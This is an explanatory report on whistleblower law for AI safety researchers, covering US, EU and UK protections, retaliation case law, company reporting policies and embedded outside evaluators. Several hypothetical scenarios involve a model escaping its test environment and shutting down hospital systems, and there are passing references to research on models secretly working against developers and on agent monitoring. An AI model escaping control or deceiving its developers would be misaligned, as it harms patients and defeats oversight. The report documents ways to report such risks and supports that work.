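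In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but another committee has jurisdiction over the bill, and 22 organisations had already written to that committee's chairman in support, according to Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one.

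Some supporters want the bill to go further. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes a ban on impeding or discouraging reports, including through confidentiality agreements. The ban would follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. AIWI also wants courts to be able to order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated. Finally, it wants the law to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

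The public disclosure proposal is the hardest to draft. An official can keep a design secret while investigating, but if a newspaper publishes it, readers in other countries can copy it. Yet a researcher who has warned her manager and the attorney general without result may have no other way to reach the people at risk. A narrow exception could let her describe the danger publicly, but not the technical details behind it.

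### Federal preemption of state laws

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself. A federal statute is the larger threat to state protections because Congress can preempt, or override, state laws.

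In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also promised federal whistleblower protection standards that state attorneys general could still enforce.

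California's section 1102.5 would probably survive federal preemption because it covers all industries and does not regulate how anyone develops a model. California's other protection, SB 53, is much more vulnerable because it applies only to frontier developers. If SB 53's duties disappeared, employees could no longer report breaches of them under section 1102.5, though they could report breaches of any federal duties that replaced them. Whether Marsh kept her right to report a danger that broke no law would depend on the federal replacement.

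The lawmakers who wrote the draft later split it into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking that bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would do much less damage to state protections, and it may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

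### Staff in the European Union and London

The law that applies to a researcher normally depends on where they work, not where the company has its headquarters. California's Labor Code covers people employed under California law, while a researcher in Dublin or London normally has to rely on local law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report either inside the company or directly to a public authority. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

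The directive does not cover dangers that break no law, but the AI Act brings more dangers under the law. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to public health and safety. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If a company ignored a warning like Marsh's, an employee in Dublin could therefore report a suspected breach without having to predict 50 casualties.

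In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers", who include employees, agency staff and many contractors. A worker can report that somebody's health or safety is in danger or likely to be, even if nobody has broken the law. She must reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. A danger to one person is enough, but a danger only to property does not count unless it also involves a crime or the breach of a legal duty. SB 53 is broader on that point, because it covers damage of more than $1 billion even if nobody gets hurt.

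British workers can report to their employer, to a legal adviser, or to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit. The list includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety, but Britain has no general AI regulator. A researcher in London worried that a model could escape might therefore struggle to find the right regulator.

### Confidentiality and exit agreements

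Employees at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements promising not to disclose the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret.

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign both kinds of promise, with their vested equity at stake. The San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, told a Senate hearing that anyone who refused would lose all their equity, and that the agreement also forbade signers to tell anyone they had signed it. Ordinary exit agreements offer extra money in return for silence, whereas OpenAI's put at risk pay that employees had already earned.

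Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless the promise bound both sides. They still had to protect confidential information.

SB 53 would help only partly if a company tried this today. It bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the recipients listed in the statute, or from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. But a contract that banned public criticism while allowing those reports would probably comply. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, so SB 53 would have done little to help him. The law also doesn't mention equity, although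 taking someone's shares because of a protected report could still be retaliation.

Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company may claim that its test results are trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law can't count on that immunity. SB 53's protection has no exception for trade secrets, which makes it the safer basis for such a report.

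Under European and British law, a worker cannot sign away the right to make a protected disclosure, and any contract term that would prevent her from making one has no effect.

### Three possible reports

Suppose that Marsh, after more trials, has good reason to believe that the next model could escape and shut down hospital computers on its own, seriously injuring several hundred patients. Her company plans to launch the model without a safeguard. No American law or published company promise forbids the launch. She could tell her manager, a researcher at an outside evaluator such as METR, or a journalist. The table shows how each law would treat her report if she worked where that law applies.

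| Law | Manager | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No, because she suspects no breach | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | No | No |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Probably | Probably not | No |
| EU directive | Probably, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Only if the company uses the evaluator to receive reports | Under strict conditions |
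| British law | Yes | If company procedure allows it, or under strict conditions | Under strict conditions |

The report to her manager has the best protection. SB 53 requires no particular wording, but Marsh should explain in her email why she expects so many injuries. If she wrote only that the model had "escaped its test environment," the company could later argue that she had reported an ordinary defect.

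American laws do not treat outside evaluators as protected recipients of disclosures, even though an evaluator may understand a researcher's results better than any official would. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni after they had been in contact with outside safety researchers. Their messages to outsiders would probably not count as protected reports under California law, even if everything they said was true and important. Their arguments inside OpenAI might count if they described a danger grave enough for SB 53 or a suspected breach of law. A company can authorise its staff to talk to an evaluator, as OpenAI did with Korbak, but an employer's permission is weaker than a legal right, and the two sides can later disagree about what it covered.

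Going to a journalist is the riskiest choice. In the EU, Marsh could go public if the authorities had failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. In Britain, she would need to believe her claims were substantially true and not be acting for personal gain. She would usually also need to have already raised the matter or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and going to the press would have to be reasonable in the circumstances. None of the American laws in the table would protect her for going to the press.

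If Marsh told her manager in November and a newspaper in December, the law would still protect her report to her manager. But the company could say it dismissed her for talking to the newspaper, and she would have to challenge that explanation in court.

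## How courts decide whether a bad review was retaliation

In a California court, an employee who claims retaliation must show that she made a protected report, that her employer took an adverse action against her, and that the report contributed to that action. An adverse action is one serious enough for retaliation law to apply. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but a low rating may not, because it could lead to the loss of a large bonus or only to an unpleasant meeting.

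### When a low rating is an adverse action

The California Supreme Court's *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal USA, Inc.* (2005) set the state's main test for retaliation. Elysa Yanowitz was a regional sales manager whose reviews had been above expectations for a decade. In the fall of 1997, an executive told her to dismiss a saleswoman he did not find attractive enough. Yanowitz kept asking for a proper reason and never dismissed the woman. From April 1998, Yanowitz's supervisor pressed one of her subordinates for complaints about her. In July he sent Yanowitz a memo criticising her work, and she soon went on stress leave and did not return.

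Yanowitz wanted the law to cover anything reasonably likely to deter employees from complaining. The court chose a narrower test, under which the action must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. It told judges to read those words generously, so they cover treatment likely to harm a reasonable employee's job performance or chances of promotion, but not acts that merely anger or upset someone.

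The judges cited earlier cases that treated undeserved bad reviews as adverse actions, but they did not decide whether the July memo would have been enough by itself. They considered it together with the search for complaints, the criticism in front of her staff and an implied threat of dismissal. The court let her claim go to trial without deciding whether L'Oréal had retaliated.

Yanowitz sued under discrimination law, but later that year a state appeal court applied the same test to section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, in *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (Davis, 2005). SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers, forbids retaliation without defining it, so courts will probably use the test again. A rating that cuts Marsh's bonus or puts her on an improvement plan should then meet the test, while one critical sentence in a good review probably should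 not. A mediocre rating that has no immediate effect but makes her more likely to be chosen for redundancy later is harder to judge, and she would need evidence that the rating had increased that risk.

Federal discrimination law uses a test closer to the one Yanowitz wanted. In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $43,500 to Sheila White, a railway worker who had complained about her supervisor's remarks on women. The company moved her from driving a forklift to heavier, dirtier work on the track. It later suspended her without pay for 37 days, though it eventually gave her back pay. The court held that retaliation includes any action, even outside the workplace, that could well dissuade a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination.

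A low rating that leaves pay unchanged could meet that test if it would discourage a reasonable employee from complaining. The Ninth Circuit's *10.11 Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” Defined*, guidance for federal trial judges in the western states, confirms that a retaliatory act need not affect the terms of employment. But Title VII protects complaints about discrimination, so Marsh could not use it for a safety warning. If Congress passes the AI whistleblower bill, courts will have to choose a test for that law too.

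An employer can also retaliate by making it harder for an employee to report again. In a later harassment case, the California Supreme Court held that conduct that effectively takes away an employee's means of reporting racial harassment can be an adverse action. Marsh's lawyers could cite that ruling by analogy if her company cut her off from its safety reporting channel.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive largely settles whether a bad review is harmful enough to count as retaliation. Article 19 lists negative performance assessments, along with dismissal and withheld promotion, among the forms of retaliation that member states must prohibit. An employee in Dublin can therefore concentrate on why she received the rating.

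### The report as one reason among several

A manager who marks Marsh down may be annoyed about the delayed launch and also believe that she built too few tests. Courts used to handle such mixed reasons badly. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), a unanimous California Supreme Court decision, settled which test applies under section 1102.5.

Wallen Lawson looked after products in hardware stores for PPG, a paint company. PPG judged him by his sales and by scores from managers who watched him work. His first score was the highest possible, but later scores fell and he often missed sales targets. In spring 2017 PPG put him on an improvement plan. Lawson says that his supervisor told him that spring to tint slow-selling paint in colours nobody had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained to the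 company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson's scores. Some months later it dismissed Lawson for failing to meet the plan's goals.

A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson could not show that the company's stated reason was a pretext hiding the real one. Kruger explained that this was the wrong test. An employer can have both a genuine reason and a retaliatory one, and the employee needs to prove only the retaliatory one.

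The correct test is in section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action. A contributing factor is one that played some part, even if other reasons did too. The employer is then liable unless it shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard requires a high probability, though the law sets no exact figure.

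Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Marsh's warning contributed to her low rating, and a 70 per cent chance that she would have received the same rating anyway. Marsh has met her burden of proof, which requires a probability above 50 per cent. The company must show a high probability, and 70 per cent probably falls short of that. Marsh would therefore win, even though the jury thinks the warning probably did not change her rating.

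SB 53 has the same two burdens in almost the same words (section 1107.1, FindLaw's copy). They apply once a covered employee has made a report that the law protects.

### Intent

A manager may have no ill will toward Marsh and still deduct points for the six weeks she spent on her warning. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on fraud against shareholders, covers a similar situation. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and eventually recommended removing him despite having recently given him a strong review.

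The US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that an employee in Murray's position must prove that the report contributed to the employer's action, but does not have to prove "retaliatory intent" (SCOTUSblog, 2024). It sent the case back to the lower court. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Justice Samuel Alito added that the employee must still show that her protected conduct was a reason for the decision, even though she need not show ill will.

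California's position is less clear. Two years before the Murray decision, Kruger accepted that liability under section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent. The difference from Murray may be small if "intent" means only that the manager counted the report against the employee. But it could decide a case if a California court required a wish to punish, because managers who resent lost time often have no such wish.

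### The company's defence

An employee can prove that her report contributed to her dismissal and still lose. Justia's *Ververka v. Dept. of Veterans Affairs* describes an administrator at a California veterans' home who reported safety and health problems. A jury found that his reports were contributing factors in his removal, but that his employer would have removed him anyway, so the employer was not liable.

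Records from before the employee's report are the best evidence for this defence. In Han v. Pfizer, a federal court in California ruled for the drug company without a trial. According to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* (2026), the employee worked in compliance, reported suspected illegal activity and repeated his concerns when he challenged a notice of underperformance. The court rejected Pfizer's argument that finding such problems was simply his job. But Pfizer had repeatedly made the same criticisms in years of reviews before he reported anything, so the judge found that it would have dismissed him anyway.

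The EU Whistleblower Directive places more of the burden of proof on the employer. An employee has to show that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. Under Article 21, the court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

| Law | What the employee has to show | What the employer then has to show |
|---|---|---|
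| California, section 1102.5 | The report contributed to the action | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| California, SB 53 | The same | The same |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The report contributed, even without retaliatory intent | Much the same as in California |
| EU directive | A report and a detriment | That it had duly justified grounds |

### Timing, earlier ratings and comparable colleagues

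Courts usually have to infer a manager's reasons from circumstances. Timing is the easiest circumstance to prove, but it is weak evidence when the company had already scheduled the review. If a company rates staff every six months, a concern raised on a random date has about an even chance of falling within the 90 days before a rating. With annual reviews, the chance is about a quarter. An unscheduled review two weeks after a researcher raises a concern is more suspicious.

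Earlier ratings help an employee most when they show that the employer changed its standards, not just its opinion. L'Oréal could point to old criticism of Yanowitz's listening skills and complaints from stores, but it had made similar criticisms for years while rating her above expectations and paying her the highest bonuses in her division. The California Supreme Court also gave weight to the supervisor's search for complaints, which suggested that he wanted grounds to discipline her. After Yanowitz sent the supervisor a memo, another executive wrote him a note saying that she was "writing everything" and asking if he was too. The supervisor then wrote three critical memos about events from the previous weeks, and late notes like these can hurt the employer.

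Changing explanations raise a similar doubt. If Marsh's manager tells her in April that she built too few tests, and her dismissal letter in June cites poor collaboration, a jury may conclude that neither was the real reason. But both reasons could be true, and a short letter may leave one out. The company's position is stronger if its records from April mention both.

The ratings of comparable colleagues are probably the best evidence. Suppose Marsh built six tests and got a low rating, while a colleague who built five and raised no concerns got "Excellent". The company would have to explain the difference. Ratings are confidential, though, so Marsh would probably see her colleague's only after she sued and her lawyers could demand documents. In a small team, the company can also usually find some difference between two researchers' projects to explain the different ratings.

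### How unclear standards affect both sides

Judges won't want to decide whether Marsh's five months on a failed training method were good science. If the company never set criteria for such work, both sides will struggle to prove their claims about her performance. The result can then depend on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose the jury thinks there is exactly a 50 per cent chance that Marsh deserved her low rating. Under the old test, she would lose because she had to prove that the company's reason was false. Under section 1102.6, she would win if she had first shown that her warning contributed to the rating, because the company must then prove that it would have rated her the same way without the warning. This difference mattered in Lawson's case, where the federal judge accepted PPG's subjective scores as a legitimate reason even though the supervisor Lawson had accused took part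 in nearly all of the scoring.

Vague criteria still make the employee's first step harder, because she can't show that she met clear targets and that something else must explain the rating. Her manager can plausibly testify that he was disappointed with her judgement, so she has to find other evidence that the warning played a part.

The defence also depends on what this particular company would have done, whether or not that was fair. A manager can win by showing that he marks down every failed experiment, even if most researchers would disagree with him. Supervisors often disagree, so another one would quite likely have rated Marsh higher, but evidence of that does not directly show what Marsh's own manager would have done. Written criteria from before the review year would help a company that applied them honestly and make it easier to expose one that did not.

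### California's 90-day presumption

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), in effect since January 2024, created a "rebuttable presumption" in the employee's favour if the employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of protected activity, such as a complaint. A court then assumes retaliation unless the employer offers evidence against it.

SB 497 put the presumption in section 98.6 of the California Labor Code and in the state's equal pay law, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains. Smith (2026), a guide by a California employment lawyer, presents the presumption as part of the state's whistleblower law, section 1102.5, but the bill amended that section without adding the presumption to it. Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for conduct described in Chapter 5 of another part of the code, which contains section 1102.5.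 An employee who reports a suspected breach of law can therefore use the presumption, but she should base her claim on section 98.6 as well as section 1102.5.

The employee protections in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) are in a different chapter, 5.1, which section 98.6 does not mention, and the bill contains no 90-day presumption of its own. No court appears to have decided whether the presumption in section 98.6 covers them anyway. That section also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them", which could include an employee's rights under SB 53, but the sentence on reinstatement and lost wages, just before the presumption, omits those words. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore cannot be sure the presumption will apply.

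The presumption's effect is also limited. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law*, the employer has to give a legitimate reason first, and the employee then has to show that it is a pretext. On that reading, the presumption helps the employee at the start of a claim but leaves the same final burden that defeated Lawson in the lower court. Section 1102.6 removes that burden, but only for claims under section 1102.5, so an employee would want to bring both claims.

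### A worked claim

Lena Ortiz, a second invented researcher, tests models at a large developer in San Francisco. On March 1 she emails her manager that the company is about to launch a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires. On April 20, 50 days after the email, she receives a rating of "Needs Improvement". On June 10, 101 days after the email, the company dismisses her for poor performance.

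Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so Ortiz has reported a suspected breach of law. Section 1102.5 protects that report, and SB 53 does too if she is a covered employee. The rating is probably an adverse action. If the company uses Meta's bonus scale and her target bonus is $60,000 a year, the drop from "Excellent" costs her $39,000.

The 90 days end on May 30, so they cover the rating but not the dismissal, which came 11 days later. The table also shows what would change if Ortiz had good reason to fear a catastrophe but the launch broke no law or published promise.

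| | She reports a suspected breach | She reports a lawful but catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Section 1102.5, and SB 53 if covered | SB 53, if covered |
| Presumption for the rating, day 50 | Yes, through section 98.6 | Doubtful |
| Presumption for the dismissal, day 101 | No | No |
| Ortiz's burden without the presumption | Report contributed | Report contributed |
| Company's burden after that | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |

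Missing the 90 days does not end Ortiz's claim over her dismissal. If the dismissal letter relies on the April rating, and her warning contributed to that rating, then the warning also contributed to the dismissal. A court could consider both acts together, as in Yanowitz's case. Ortiz may also have started a new 90-day period if she objected to the rating in writing on April 28 and repeated her report of the missing test, since the dismissal came 43 days later. A court might treat the repetition as a new protected report or as part of the old one.

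Whether she wins then depends on the records. Suppose her manager had noted missed deadlines since the previous autumn, had shown her the notes, and had dismissed another researcher with a similar record who had raised no concerns. The company would have a good chance of proving, as Pfizer did, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose instead that her last two ratings were "Excellent", the first critical note dates from March 5, and a colleague who finished less work kept a good rating. A jury could easily find that the warning contributed to her dismissal, and the company would have little evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

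Many real cases will be less clear. Ortiz might have missed two deadlines in the winter, with one note about them, and three more in the spring while she argued about the launch. The company would have to separate the missed deadlines that her warning caused from the rest. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency could not do this when investigators asked them.

### Remedies and deadlines

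If Ortiz wins under section 98.6, she can get her job back and recover lost wages and benefits. She can also receive a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which is less than two weeks' pay for someone earning $350,000 a year. Section 1102.5 has a similar penalty, and employees can sue under it for damages. Lost equity may be worth far more than either penalty, but the two sides will probably dispute how many shares she would have earned and what they are worth.

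SB 53 lets a court award lawyers' fees and order temporary relief before the case ends. To get that relief, Ortiz would need to show reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, and the court would have to consider whether her treatment might deter colleagues from speaking up. The order would stay in force during an appeal. It could help her by keeping her employed while her equity vested, but it could not stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct. Section 1107.1 does not mention damages, though it leaves all other legal remedies available. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million are for breaches of the developer's own duties, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

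An employee has one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to Smith. The deadline for a lawsuit can be longer. In Lokker v. Walmart, the Ninth Circuit held that a one-year limit does not apply to claims for compensatory damages under section 1102.5. The usual period is probably three years, but Ortiz would be safer acting within one.

A complaint can sometimes cover acts that would otherwise be too old. L'Oréal argued that Yanowitz could not rely on anything more than a year before her complaint, which would have excluded the search for negative comments about her. The California Supreme Court allowed the earlier acts because a jury could see them as part of one continuing course of conduct. They were similar, happened fairly often and had not yet made it clear that further talks would be useless. That ruling concerned discrimination law, and a formal annual rating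 looks more final than a series of hostile conversations, so it would be risky for a researcher to postpone a claim in reliance on it.

### Arbitration and cost

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. SB 53 does not ban this requirement. Arbitration may be quicker than a trial, but other researchers would probably never learn how the company had defended its ratings, and the decision would not set a precedent for interpreting SB 53.

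In California, an employer that pays the arbitrator's fees late can lose the right to arbitrate, which would let the employee go to court. The state's Supreme Court softened this rule in 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *2026 California Labor Employment Update* (2025). An employer can now ask to keep the right if it paid late through an honest mistake, but it can still lose the right if it deliberately refuses to pay.

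Lawyers' fees often decide whether anyone brings a claim at all. Let p be the chance of winning, D the damages and F the employee's legal fees. If she always paid her own fees, her expected gain would be pD − F. If the employer paid them whenever she won, it would be

pD − (1 − p)F

Suppose Ortiz has an even chance of winning and her fees would be $150,000. The first row below is for a lost bonus. The second is for the dismissal, assuming it costs her $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in equity.

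| Claim | Damages | Expected gain if she pays her own fees | Expected gain if the employer pays when she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating only | $39,000 | −$130,500 | −$55,500 |
| Dismissal | $500,000 | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Under section 1102.5, a court can make the employer pay the employee's legal fees, but only if she wins. Greenberg Traurig's *Court of Appeals Decision May Offer Employers Relief for Attorneys' Fees* (2025) reports that a California appeal court overturned a fee award in July 2025 because the employer had proved that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee can therefore convince a jury that her warning contributed to her dismissal and still have to pay her own lawyers. Some lawyers take a share of the damages instead of charging by the hour, but a share of $39,000 would not cover their work.

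## Safeguards inside AI companies and in other safety-critical industries

Suing over one bonus usually costs more than a researcher could recover, so a researcher whose rating falls after she raises a safety concern depends mostly on her employer's rules for protection. Some AI companies have published procedures for raising concerns, and in 2026 two of them began letting outside assessors work among their staff. Few of these arrangements cover performance ratings. Banking, aviation and nuclear power have had longer to develop protections for people whose job is to raise objections.

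### Company policies on raising concerns

OpenAI has published the fullest policy, which it first issued in October 2024. In January, OpenAI (2026) expanded it from three pages to 13. The revised policy covers employees, interns and contractors, and treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct. Safety concerns include unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

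OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions. If that doesn't work, they can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report anonymously, and the team can send them questions without learning who they are.

The compliance team then consults experts on the subject. It checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether they decided correctly. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but the policy gives employees no right to appeal to that committee themselves. A June 2024 open letter by AI company employees had gone further, calling for anonymous channels to the board and regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around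 oversight and whistleblower protections*.

OpenAI treats complaints of retaliation as misconduct reports, which can lead to a formal investigation. It forbids any adverse action against someone for raising a concern in good faith, including dismissal, demotion and isolation, but adds that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". If "honest" applies to both feedback and performance management, a low rating given to punish a researcher for raising a concern is still retaliation. If it applies only to feedback, the company could call any rating performance management and deny that it was retaliation. The general ban favours the first reading, but a researcher with a low rating would have to argue the point with the people who run the process.

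Reviews also come too late for one of the checks in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing some investigations, including those into retaliation and harassment. If a case closed on December 1, any follow-up would come by January 15, but an employee on GitLab's 2026 calendar would not have discussed her review until late April. OpenAI offers no such check to an employee who has raised only a safety concern.

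The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, which supports part of OpenAI's account of the October dismissals. The policy doesn't name the approved channels or explain how staff may talk to outside evaluators.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments on handling dangerous models. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer's conduct. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the policy works, with internal and external reviews. This monitoring could show whether people who used the channel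 later got lower performance ratings, but AIWI had no details of what the company measures, and its account of the policy doesn't mention ratings.

Google and Meta forbid retaliation in their public codes of conduct. But as of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell who would investigate a safety researcher's report at these companies, or whether the researcher could take it to the board. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel but doesn't require them to publish its rules.

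### How outsiders assess the policies

AIWI measured OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and the EU Whistleblower Directive. A professor of business ethics, an employment lawyer and other specialists contributed to the analysis. In a preliminary check of the 2026 revision, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical.

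AIWI still objected that the policy has no appeals procedure, that the compliance team's independence from executives is unclear, and that employees may be unable to enforce the company's promises in court. It also found no commitment to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. AIWI's preliminary assessment does not discuss the exclusion of performance management, which may matter more to a researcher like Marsh than any of these gaps.

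The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded companies in six areas, using 35 indicators drawn from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Whistleblowing policies are one part of the governance grade, so a good overall grade is weak evidence that a company treats dissenting researchers fairly. It could instead reflect better safety tests or risk reports.

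Publishing a policy also doesn't make the channel safe to use. AIWI reports that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported internally, while internal reporters accounted for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the agency had documented. If both figures described the same group of people, internal reporters would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of the others:

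(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. An employer also can't punish a report to the government that it never hears about. But AI researchers often have little choice but to report internally, since only the company can fix a training run or hold a launch at short notice. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally.

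### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who has access similar to an employee's to a company's systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow.

On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, their access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the highest level.

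OpenAI had already run a small trial from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how the company monitors its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

In November OpenAI announced longer assessments. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares the pilot's terms with those of the two earlier arrangements.

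| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Contact with staff | Company encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff; others only after OpenAI becomes involved |
| What the company can withhold from the public | Customer data, legally privileged information, some details of model architecture | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
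| Freedom to discuss redactions | Can describe and dispute them | Could not disclose them independently | Can explain how they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are more generous than OpenAI's. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

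### What staff may tell the evaluators

Anthropic encourages employees to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. The main exception is information such as model architectures, which the company considers likely to leak, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation in the Hindustan Times.

OpenAI's rules are more complicated. Suppose Marsh worked there, was not on the approved list, and told an Apollo assessor that the company had cut short some tests. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing this with her in any depth. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited the findings.

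There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because a remark over lunch may be wrong or refer to an old version of the model. But if the request identified Marsh, the company would learn that she had spoken. The Integrity Line would give her more privacy. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but asking also tells the company whom they want to see.

The October dismissals made this uncertainty worse. The three researchers wrote in their letter, quoted by the Financial Express, that former colleagues no longer knew which kinds of work with outside experts the company allowed. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. With a written rule that included examples, staff would know what they could discuss, and the company would find it easier to prove a real breach.

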